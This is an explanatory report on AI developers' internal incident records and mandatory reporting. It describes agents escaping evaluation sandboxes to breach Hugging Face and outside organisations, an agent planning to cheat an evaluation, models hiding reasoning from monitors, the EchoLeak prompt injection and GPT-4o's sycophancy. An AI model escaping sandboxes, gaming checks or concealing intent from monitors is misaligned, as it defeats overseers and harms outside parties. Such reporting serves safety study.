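# Internal incident and near-miss records at AI developers and the case for mandatory reporting

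## What AI developers record about their own failures, and who can read it

Companies that develop artificial intelligence keep records of what goes wrong while they build, test and use their models. These records include security alerts, engineers' fault tickets, stored test logs, notes to management and post-mortems (written accounts of what happened and why). Most concern small faults, but a few describe events that harmed another company or nearly caused serious damage. Outsiders have usually learned of those events late and in the developer's own words. California and the European Union now require developers to report some serious events to public authorities. Whether developers should also have to report events that caused no harm is an open question.

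The companies that matter most here are the developers of frontier models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes these as the most capable foundation models, which are general-purpose technologies that take large amounts of data and computing power to produce. Frontier developers include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, Google and Meta.

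### Training, testing and internal use

A developer first trains a model to predict text from a very large collection of writing. The developer later uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more common. Many of these tasks now require an agent, an AI model that uses tools over many steps, for example to run code or use websites. Each attempt can leave a transcript, which is a stored log of the agent's actions and often the reasoning it wrote along the way (its "chain of thought"). The developer also has notes on the data, scoring rules and settings used in the training run.

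Evaluations are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. In a technical report of August 2026, OpenAI describes ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can discover and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI runs it without the filters that would block such activity in a product, in order to measure the most the model can do. The agents therefore work in sandboxes, closed computing environments meant to keep them away from the internet and other systems. OpenAI also uses sandboxes for some of its training. In its research environment, each run had its own container with a command line, Python and sometimes a browser, and an internal store supplied software packages so agents did not need to fetch them from outside. Evaluations can produce many runs. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 from its stored cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported.

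Security monitoring also produces records. On 27 June 2026 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep, in which a program probes a network for ways in. Responders traced it to agents in an ExploitGym evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI therefore had an alert, an investigation and a decision on record two weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

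Internal use is a developer's own use of a model, including one it has not released. Employees have agents write code or run experiments, and this work produces transcripts, error reports and complaints to colleagues. An unreleased model has no customers who could notice a fault and complain about it, as they can with a released product. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

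### Hazard, precursor, near miss, incident

Four terms describe how far an event has gone. The examples use one fictional company, whose AI agent deletes old files from its servers.

| Term | Meaning | Invented event |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A condition that could lead to harm, before anything has happened | The agent's account has permission to delete the backups as well as the old files. |
| Precursor | An earlier, smaller event that turns out to have been a step towards an accident | The agent deletes one backup folder. An engineer restores it and closes the ticket. |
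| Near miss | An event that could have caused serious harm but did not, through luck or a late safeguard | The agent sends a command to delete every backup. It fails because a technician happens to have unplugged the disks that afternoon. |
| Incident | An event in which an AI system, or a failure in securing or training it, caused harm or broke a limit its developer had set | A month later the agent sends the same command with the disks plugged in, and a hospital loses its records. |

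Any rule that requires engineers to report precursors makes them decide what to write down, and whom to tell, before they know whether a more serious failure will follow. Nobody could have identified the folder's deletion as a precursor on the day it happened. It became one only when the hospital lost its records, long after the ticket had been closed.

Specialists define "incident" and "hazard" in different ways. The OECD paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) reserves "incident" for events that lead to actual harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. It classes near misses as hazards. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count near misses as incidents. They use "hazard" for a flaw in the system itself, and "situation" once that flaw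 interacts with the outside world. They found no consensus definition as of July 2025. In aviation, according to the AI Incident Database's *Defining an "AI Incident"*, an accident involves substantial damage or loss of life, while an incident is a case in which the risk of an accident rises substantially.

The definition of "incident" determines which events a reporting duty covers. If an agent escapes its sandbox but damages nothing, it has broken a limit, so the escape is an incident in the table's sense, but under the OECD's definition it is at most a hazard. Legislators in California and the EU wrote their own definitions, each with its own threshold. California's SB 53 covers "critical safety incidents", and the EU AI Act covers "serious incidents". Perset and Aranda did leave some room for precursors by including a "series of events" in their definition, because smaller incidents can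 accumulate into a serious one.

### Four kinds of record

Security lapses are the most familiar kind of recorded event. For example, an outsider gets into the company's systems, as happened at OpenAI in 2023, or staff leave a password where someone can find it. Any software company has records of such lapses and people to deal with them.

Other records concern agents that did things nobody had asked for. In May 2026 an OpenAI agent in a training run needed a protein database file it could not reach. It left a note in the shared package store for any agent elsewhere that might have the file: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The task's designers had not foreseen this behaviour, though it had involved no break-in at that point and caused no damage.

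Evaluation surprises are test results that the testers were not looking for, or that show that the test itself is faulty. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) mentions an OpenAI agent whose written reasoning contained a plan to cheat an evaluation by skipping the checks on its code. This is a case of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training or testing in a way the designers did not intend.

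In a training accident, a mistake in the data, scoring or settings changes a model in a way its developer did not want. The April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering is a mild, well-known example. OpenAI suspected that it was caused by a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial on their own.

One event can belong in several of these files. The note about the protein file came out of a training task that the agent could not complete as set. It was also an unexpected agent action, and it became a security matter because the agents later used the package store to reach the internet. OpenAI concluded that such behaviour does "not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". Part of the difficulty is that information may not reach the people who need it. In late May, an internal team saw agents using the store as a message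 board, but OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know that the board existed or why it mattered.

### What a useful record contains

A record is useful to others if someone who was not there can work out from it why the event happened. Investigators call this root-cause analysis, which means tracing an event back to the conditions that made it possible. Ezell and colleagues describe what it requires when the event involves an AI agent, drawing on methods from aviation and other safety-critical fields.

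They sort causes into three groups. System factors are choices the developer made beforehand: the training data and feedback, the training method, the standing instructions to the model (its system prompt) and the scaffolding, which is the ordinary code that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors belong to the occasion, such as a vague task, a tool with too many permissions or a web page with hidden instructions. The third group, cognitive errors, covers what the agent itself got wrong. It may have overlooked something, misunderstood it, chosen badly or bungled a sensible choice. (The authors use the term for observable faults in behaviour and do not assume a human-like mind.)

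To find out which causes apply, an investigator needs activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools. The user's request and the web pages the agent read help identify contextual causes, and a change log, which lists what the developer altered between versions, helps identify system factors. A summary without the transcript omits the best evidence, the agent's written reasoning and actions, which bear on all three groups of causes. Ezell and colleagues do not ask for all of this in every report. A report could include redacted logs, the exact model version and a description of the tools, while the developer keeps the complete logs in case an investigator asks for them.

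The paper's worked example is EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office software. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot would give away confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and public notices describe it. But outsiders can't tell from those notices whether Copilot failed to distinguish the hidden commands from its user's requests or recognized them and complied anyway, or whether the fix was adequate. To find out, an investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and the change log for the fix.

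Even a full transcript may not show why a model acted as it did, because the written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action. Ezell and colleagues cite an experiment that found penalising a model for reasoning about reward hacking could lead it to hide the behaviour. A transcript may also have been deleted or never stored. In 2025 Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a violation of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI offered to store nothing for some approved customers.

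A larger gap in the list is that it includes little about people. The aviation classification scheme that Ezell and colleagues cite as a model has whole levels for supervision and for the organisation, but their own three groups cover only the system, its surroundings and the agent. Even a perfect set of transcripts from June 2026 would not show that OpenAI's on-call staff had looked at the port sweep and let the evaluation continue. That decision is recorded in the tickets and the responders' notes, and a near-miss record needs both kinds of information to be useful for learning. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to covering the human side. Its list of what developers could document includes the people involved in an incident, its causes and the response, along with occasions on which the company's own procedures failed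 or went unused.

### Why public databases miss these events

Several organisations keep public records of AI incidents. The best known collection is the AI Incident Database, which volunteers and editors compile from published reports. Its stated purpose is to record problems caused by AI systems in real-world use. The database held over 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports in 2024, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024).

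The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) limits the database to publicly documented harm or near harm, and normally excludes errors that stay inside testing and have no further consequence. Near harm counts only if something independent of the system prevented the damage. A robot's dangerous movement is near harm if a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. An agent that tries and fails to leave its sandbox in a laboratory would normally be excluded too, because the sandbox contained it. This rule is sensible for a catalogue of public harms, but it removes most of the data needed to measure how often agents try to escape.

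The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses a wider definition but has the same gap in coverage. Under Perset and Aranda's definition, hazards can arise at any stage of a system's life, including development. However, the monitor finds its events in the news, so it can't include an alert that no journalist has heard of, even if the alert fits the definition. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it draws on a service that processes over 150,000 articles a day, and language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories. The OECD acknowledges that the result is probably only a subset of what happens, and has been developing a channel for open submissions.

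Reliance on the press also makes the totals harder to interpret. Reports in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, but TIME attributes part of the rise in incidents to greater media attention. The entries also seldom explain the events they record. Ezell and colleagues point out that these databases lack activity logs, system details and tool information. Two crashes of the same self-driving car can therefore look alike even if unexpected braking caused one and a misread stop sign caused the other. Wei and Heim add that the databases have little support from industry, which holds most of the transcripts, and that most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society.

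### Who can read a record today

Engineers, researchers and on-call security staff see the raw records first, and managers largely see what those people pass up to them. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, sits near the top of that chain and makes recommendations to the company's leadership. Above that group is a Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI began writing rules, graded by severity, on which kinds of model behaviour staff must escalate.

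Developers show some internal material to outsiders they invite. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot exercise that METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, ran with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. Each company gave METR access to internal models with their raw chains of thought, and non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts with METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which is far more than any public database has. However, OpenAI decided whom to invite, and the investigation's scope did not include checking the claims in the company's own report.

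Regulators receive the reports that the law requires developers to send. Under SB 53, developers report to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Under the EU AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models report to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises them. Many countries have nothing comparable. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for incident reporting and near-miss sharing.

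Everyone else, including rival developers who could make good use of the information, depends on what a developer chooses to publish or a journalist finds out, and developers have commercial and legal reasons to keep quiet. Kolt and colleagues proposed that companies which contribute records of incidents and near misses should receive those of others in return, while details of training would go only to governments. Events in July 2026 gave some idea of how useful such an exchange might be. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July. Two days later Anthropic began to search its own stored transcripts, and by the following day it had found three incidents in which Claude had reached the internet during a test and affected an outside organisation. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations, neither of which had noticed the incident.

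## The 2023 break-in at OpenAI and why developers keep quiet

Early in 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details about the design of its AI technology. Executives told the board, and they told employees at an all-hands meeting in San Francisco that April, but they did not tell the public. The public learned of the break-in in July 2024 from The New York Times, which had spoken to two people familiar with the incident. The Star in Malaysia also ran the Times article, under the title *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

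The intruder took the details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest work, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. The theft was therefore less serious than the loss of a model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy, though it was still a loss of research secrets. Researchers discussing an unreleased model are likely to mention which methods worked and which failed, and a rival could use that information without seeing the code.

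According to the two sources, the executives decided not to announce the break-in publicly because the intruder had taken no information about customers or partners. They also believed the intruder was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, so they did not consider the theft a threat to national security. OpenAI did not inform the FBI or any other law enforcement agency.

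OpenAI could check for itself whether customer data had been stolen. It is harder for a company to identify an intruder and whoever they work for, and the FBI might have confirmed or corrected the executives' belief about the intruder. Their view of the stakes, though, was not unusual at the time. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the Times in June 2024 that the theft of her company's latest technology would probably not do great harm to society. She was talking about models far less capable than the agents that broke into Hugging Face two years later.

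### The dispute over the memo

News of the break-in made some OpenAI employees fear that China or another foreign adversary could steal the company's technology. One of them was Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical program manager whose work concerned serious harms from future AI. After the break-in, he sent the board a memo arguing that OpenAI was not doing enough to keep the Chinese government and others from stealing its secrets.

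OpenAI dismissed him in the spring of 2024. He said the company told him it was for leaking other information, but he argued that the real motive was political. Liz Bourgeois, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the Times that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that "this did not lead to his separation". She also said OpenAI disagreed with many of the claims he had since made about its work.

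The break-in gives some support to Aschenbrenner's view of OpenAI's security. But one entry into a messaging system doesn't show that a foreign state could have taken the models, and OpenAI's head of security, Matt Knight, said the company had begun investing in security years before ChatGPT. An outsider would need to see the memo, the board's response and the personnel file to judge the dismissal, and those are internal records too. So an employee thinking of writing a similar memo can't tell from the public accounts whether it would be safe.

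### What breach-notification law covers

OpenAI had no general legal duty to announce the theft. Every US state has a breach-notification law, which requires a company to warn people when an intruder has obtained certain kinds of personal information about them. California's list includes a name together with a Social Security number, driving licence number or medical details, and a user name together with its password. People who are warned can protect themselves, for example by changing the password or watching their bank account. Discussions of model design are not on the list, even if they are valuable to a competitor, because OpenAI's customers could do nothing useful with the warning.

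European law has a similar limit. The General Data Protection Regulation generally gives a company 72 hours to notify a regulator of a breach, but only if the breach involves personal data. US rules on disclosure to investors did not apply either. The Securities and Exchange Commission began requiring listed companies to disclose material cybersecurity incidents in December 2023, months after the break-in, and OpenAI was privately held. The executives observed that no customer information had been taken, which meant the law left them to decide whether to report the break-in.

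### Two security events in October 2026

Three years later, two more security events became public within two weeks. In the first, AI agents run by Cathedral, a security startup, got into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reports that they used flaws in software Anthropic bought from other companies for administration, sales, personnel and IT. They did not go through Claude or Anthropic's own code. According to Cathedral's draft report, the agents accessed salary and job-offer information, meeting transcripts, and messages in which staff discussed Anthropic's advanced models.

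Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered its systems but disputed the severity. It said that Cathedral had reached only a limited set of systems, and never the model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. According to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026), Anthropic acknowledged that some customers' contact and account details were exposed. It also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It accused Cathedral of overstating the national security implications, failing to disclose all of its testing and breaking the rules of its programme for outside testers. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to a minimum and followed normal research practice.

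Cathedral and Anthropic each have an interest in having their own version believed. Cathedral sells security, and investors valued it at $1.4 billion within months of its founding (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). Anthropic wants customers to trust it with their data. Anthropic's access logs and the transcripts of Cathedral's agents would probably settle most of the dispute, but neither is public.

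The other event took place inside OpenAI's offices, where the company found a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room on 30 September 2026. OpenAI said it used its own models to work out what the device was and who had planted it, then referred the matter to the FBI. According to the criminal complaint, a camera the company added to the room later filmed an engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, checking behind the television. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI fired him. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reported that the company said it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data.

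On 6 November the former OpenAI engineer pleaded not guilty to a single charge of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. His lawyer later argued that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to assume the investigation was complete. A judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) gives the trial date as 20 January.

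| Event | What the intruder reached or allegedly sought | Who made it public | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at OpenAI, early 2023 | Employees' discussions of new technology | The New York Times, from two anonymous sources | About 15 months after OpenAI told its staff |
| Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's systems | Staff messages, meeting transcripts, pay and job offers | Cathedral, on 26 October 2026 | Unclear, since published accounts date the disclosure but not the entry |
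| Recording device at OpenAI | Conversations in an executive meeting room | Federal authorities, on 13 October 2026, through a complaint that did not name OpenAI | 13 days after OpenAI found the device |

The developer was not the first to disclose any of these cases. OpenAI's decision to call the FBI in 2026 greatly affected when the incident became public, because a criminal charge normally produces a public court file. But that route requires a suspect to charge, so it would not reveal that an agent had nearly escaped its sandbox. Cathedral's entry became public because the people who got in wanted to talk about it, which few intruders do.

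All three cases also concern what staff write and say about the models, while the developers' reassurances concern weights, code and customer data. If OpenAI had described the 2023 theft to other developers at the time, they would have had an early warning that staff discussions needed protection too. It is impossible to know whether Anthropic would have acted on that warning.

### The reasons for silence, and what a law could change

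Nobody outside the companies can count the events they have withheld, so the evidence about their motives is mainly reasoning about incentives, with a few cases to test it against. Some of the reasons for silence would largely disappear if a law required reports and named someone to receive them.

In 2023 there was no obvious place to send a report of this kind. The FBI investigates crimes but is not set up to teach other AI developers what went wrong. Stein-Perlman, Lodemann and colleagues compiled a guide to incident reporting before the EU AI Act became law. They knew of no incident-reporting policy at any major AI developer, though one of them had heard that some developers tracked incidents. Little had changed by late 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI,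 Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

OpenAI told the institute that it had internal response plans, with on-call staff and thresholds for escalating a problem, but it had no published procedure for telling outsiders about incidents. A law can fix this by naming a body to receive reports, although that body's purpose affects what it learns. Chinese rules from 2023 already require providers of generative AI to report unlawful content to the authorities, so the government learns what models produce but little about accidents in training.

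Developers could also report to each other, but they may worry about antitrust law. US law prohibits agreements between competitors that restrain trade. If rivals regularly exchange confidential technical information, a regulator or a plaintiff may suspect that they are also coordinating prices or product releases. This risk is easy to exaggerate. In 2014 the two federal antitrust agencies said that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to cause antitrust problems.

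Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have signed an information-sharing agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. It covers exploitable flaws, unauthorised access to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Future of Life Institute describes the agreement as narrow and says it is unclear how the companies use it. A legal duty to report to a government agency would avoid the antitrust question, because it would require no agreement between competitors. The agency could then pass the lessons on.

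Employees often know about events that their company has not announced, but their contracts usually forbid them to discuss confidential matters. The Times's two sources would talk about the break-in only anonymously. In its exit papers, OpenAI had also threatened to take away equity that departing employees had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company. It released most of them from that promise in May 2024, after the press had reported on it.

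Federal trade-secret law protects people who tell an official, in confidence, about a suspected violation of law. An OpenAI employee could probably have relied on it to tell the FBI about the intruder, because the break-in was a crime. That protection is much less useful to an engineer who knows about a near miss in which nobody broke the law. A reporting statute could protect that engineer too and override any contract that says otherwise, but it could not guarantee that a manager would think well of someone who went to the authorities.

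Reputation is harder to deal with. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a 2020 report by Brundage and colleagues that Stein-Perlman and colleagues quote at length, explains that a company that describes its failure gets the bad publicity, while everyone who learns from it benefits. A candid developer can also look more careless than a silent one with an identical record.

In a 2023 survey by Schuett and colleagues, which the same guide quotes, 96% of 51 respondents agreed that developers of advanced AI should report accidents and near misses to suitable state bodies and to one another. Disagreement in principle therefore doesn't seem to be the obstacle, but believing that everyone should report gives no single company a reason to go first.

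A duty that applies to all developers removes the disadvantage of being the first to report, though reporting an incident would still be embarrassing. It also creates a new distortion, because a developer that monitors its agents closely will find more to report than one that hardly looks. Brundage and colleagues suggest having a neutral third party collect reports under a non-disclosure agreement and remove the names. That could work well in an industry with hundreds of companies, but there are only a few frontier developers, and a detailed report about a model may identify its developer to anyone who follows the field.

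Lawyers have their own reasons for caution. A good post-mortem states which safeguard failed, who knew and what they decided, all of which would help someone suing the company. In a US lawsuit, the other side can often demand such documents even if the company never published them, but it has to know that there was an event to ask about. Disclosure can also attract officials' attention, as it did when OpenAI received state subpoenas after the Hugging Face attack. A legislature can create a safe harbour, which limits the use of a report against the company that filed it, but it would be much harder to justify stopping an injured party from suing over the event itself. If a law compels reports without this protection, companies have good reason to make them as brief and uninformative as the law allows.

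Some silence protects the public. Stein-Perlman and colleagues warn that sharing an active security threat before someone has fixed it is dangerous, and that accounts of some incidents could help researchers pursue dangerous lines of AI development. Chowdhary's account of the Cathedral case identifies neither the software suppliers nor the flaws. Security researchers normally tell the supplier first and publish after the repair. The danger therefore justifies a delay, and sometimes the removal of details, but it is a poor reason for saying nothing about a flaw that the company repaired a year ago. A law can allow for this danger by keeping early reports confidential, but the agency that receives them then has to guard a list of unrepaired weaknesses at the leading AI companies, which would be an attractive target.

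Of the reasons developers keep quiet, commercial secrecy is the hardest for a law to address. Confidential reports would keep the details from rivals, at least if the agency is secure and exempt from public-records requests. But much of a report's value lies in what other developers can learn from it, and explaining a training failure well enough for a competitor to avoid it may mean revealing the data, scoring rules or method used to train the model. The 2023 intruder took commercial secrets from OpenAI's staff forum. OpenAI could have told other developers about the break-in without revealing those secrets, but it could not have told them exactly what the intruder had learned.

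## Training accidents that developers have described themselves

Despite these reasons for silence, OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of several training accidents, most of which outsiders would have had trouble discovering. A faulty scoring rule may only change a model's behavior in a way that nobody thinks to test, whereas the victim of an intruder or a runaway agent may notice the damage.

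### A reversed sign in 2019

In 2019 OpenAI researchers were teaching GPT-2, an early language model, to continue a passage of text in a positive tone. People looked at four continuations at a time and chose the best. The researchers used those choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict human approval, and then trained GPT-2 to score well with it. A model that pursues such a score too hard can drift into nonsense, so the researchers subtracted a penalty for text unlike what the original GPT-2 would have written. In simplified form, the goal was to maximise

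r − βd

where r is the predicted approval, d is the distance from the original model's writing, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

A change to the code then reversed the sign of the reward. According to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), this would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so training still favoured natural language. The software was in effect maximising −r − βd, which rewarded fluent text that people would like as little as possible. The raters had instructions to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, so GPT-2 quickly learned to write nothing else, even when the opening was innocent.

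The researchers were asleep at the time and noticed the problem only after the run had finished. They suggested letting any rater halt a training run that was going wrong, just as Toyota's Andon cord lets any worker stop the production line. The raters were well placed to do this because they could be looking at the model's output while its developers slept.

OpenAI described the accident in the research paper and again in a public post, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), both times as one of several lessons near the end. The account is a single paragraph, but it covers the cause, the effect, the discovery and a possible remedy. OpenAI had little reason to withhold it, since the model was a small research system and describing a sign error gave away no commercial secrets.

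Another failure in the same project did not involve a bug. The raters judging GPT-2's summaries of articles had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but not copying. The model learned to copy whole sentences, and raters preferred the copies to summaries written by people, probably because a copy is quick to check. The researchers did not notice this while collecting the ratings. Six years later, OpenAI had a similar problem with human approval in a product with hundreds of millions of users.

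### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model on 24 and 25 April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this could affect mental health and encourage risky behaviour.

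The fuller account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down often indicates that something went wrong, but users also tend to favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

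Before release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's, and these users seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time and researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance.

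Experienced staff also tested the model by talking to it, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". A few said its behaviour felt slightly off, though some were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI weighed these concerns against good test results and released the update because trial users had liked it. It later called this "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a poor way to settle the matter because it measured whether users liked the answers, and OpenAI had just trained the model on a signal of the same thing. A model that had learned to flatter users would probably do well on the test. The expert testers were the only people in the process whose judgement did not depend on user approval.

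Staff watched the early reactions over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April something was clearly wrong. Late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then changed its release process. It said problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could now block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the metrics looked good. It began adding tests for sycophancy and planned an optional trial phase for users who wanted to give feedback. It also promised to announce small updates and describe their known limitations. It had not done so in April because it expected the change to be subtle.

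The programmer Simon Willison (2025) criticised OpenAI's first post as thin but compared the second to a good post-mortem of a service outage. The second post is unusually useful because it covers the decision to release the model as well as the technical fault, but it is much weaker on the cause. OpenAI wrote it within a week and did not report retraining the model without the thumbs-up data to see whether the flattery disappeared. It also did not publish the testers' comments or say how many testers had doubts. Other developers can learn from the post that expert testers' doubts deserve more weight, but not how often testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out to be fine.

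### Reasoning that the reward was not meant to see

Users could see that GPT-4o had become sycophantic. A more recent group of accidents, involving the chain of thought that developers and investigators read for signs of misbehaviour, produced no such obvious change.

Suppose a model writes, "I can't fix this bug, so I'll fake the test result." If the program or model that scores its work lowers the score because of that sentence, training will make such sentences rarer. The model may stop faking results, or it may keep faking them without saying so, as OpenAI warned in March 2025. A transcript that mentions no cheating would then be weak evidence of good behaviour, so many developers try to keep the scorer from seeing the model's reasoning.

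In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, clarifying that it had continued to avoid training on the chain of thought, the model's written reasoning. A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a new model, describing its abilities, tests and risks. Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed a small exception. A technical error had let the model's reasoning affect its reward in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes (attempts at a task). The affected episodes were concentrated towards the end of training, and in all of them a simulated user asked for a long report on a topic related to misuse.

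In April 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) disclosed a much larger exposure in the training of Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that the company had released only to a small group of customers. In about 8% of the model's reinforcement learning episodes, the code that calculated the reward had access to the model's reasoning. The error affected tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. It had also affected two public models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

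| Model | Share of training episodes in which scorers could see the reasoning |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Under 0.01% from the first error; Anthropic gave no figure for the second |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic gave no figure |
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Much lower than for Opus 4.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking (OpenAI) | 1.5%, possibly of only part of the training |

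The figures for the two later Claude models come from a reader who cited Anthropic's own documents in the comments on Redwood Research's essay *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The essay itself describes an earlier case, in which scorers also saw the reasoning of Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear internally whether it wanted to prevent this.

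### Did the exposure change the models?

Anthropic said it did not know whether the error had significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning. It thought it plausible that the error had some effect on the model's ability to keep a secret or to reason without showing its reasoning.

In the SHADE-Arena test, a model has to complete an ordinary task and a harmful secret one without alerting a monitor. Opus 4.5 mentioned the secret task in its reasoning 74% of the time, and Opus 4.6 only 26%. In the February system card, Anthropic treated this as a real improvement in stealth and suggested that the omissions might come from training on earlier models' reasoning, among other things. The larger exposure, which was not yet public at the time, is another possible cause.

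The evidence from Opus 4.8 points the other way. The reader who cited its system card noted that the large fall in exposure had not significantly changed stealth on SHADE-Arena. On a separate test, though, Opus 4.8 had less control over the content of its reasoning than other recent Claude models, which should make it harder for the model to hide things in its reasoning. Comparisons between models are weak evidence because Anthropic changes many other things with each release.

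Anthropic had also tested whether Opus 4.6 was hiding information in the wording of its reasoning. It retrained the underlying model on two sets of mathematical reasoning, one as Opus 4.6 had written it and one paraphrased, and the scores were similar with both. This is good evidence against a hidden code, at least in mathematics, but a model that left its bad intentions out of its reasoning would also pass the test. Anthropic also used a version from before the end of training, and the exposure it knew about was concentrated near the end.

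One commenter on Redwood's essay argued that the larger error might have had no effect, because the affected tasks had checkable results and the score would have depended only on whether the model finished the job. Others replied that a scorer that reads a plan to cheat in the model's reasoning may well give a lower score. Anthropic's account supports the replies, because it says that in some cases the reasoning went to preference models, which are AI models that judge how good a response is.

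Redwood was more concerned about Anthropic's procedures than about the models, which it did not consider very dangerous. It estimated that someone could have found the larger error in a few hours by looking at 100 random examples of what the scorers were given. If 8% of episodes are affected, a random sample of 100 would miss them all only about 1 time in 4,000 (0.92 to the power of 100). The same check would miss an error that affects 0.01% of episodes about 99% of the time.

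Redwood called its account of what happened inside Anthropic wild speculation. The person checking would have needed to know that scorers were not supposed to see the reasoning. Redwood also noted that Anthropic's safety case did not depend much on readable reasoning, so the lapse may not be typical of its safety work. It thanked Anthropic for the disclosure and praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the same mistake.

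### OpenAI's search of its own training runs

OpenAI had made the same mistake. It built a system to detect this kind of exposure automatically, ran it on past training, and found that AI graders had been reading the reasoning of several recent models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's account, which OpenAI had shown Redwood before publishing it. Redwood's earlier praise had been reasonable given the public evidence, but OpenAI itself had not known about the exposure.

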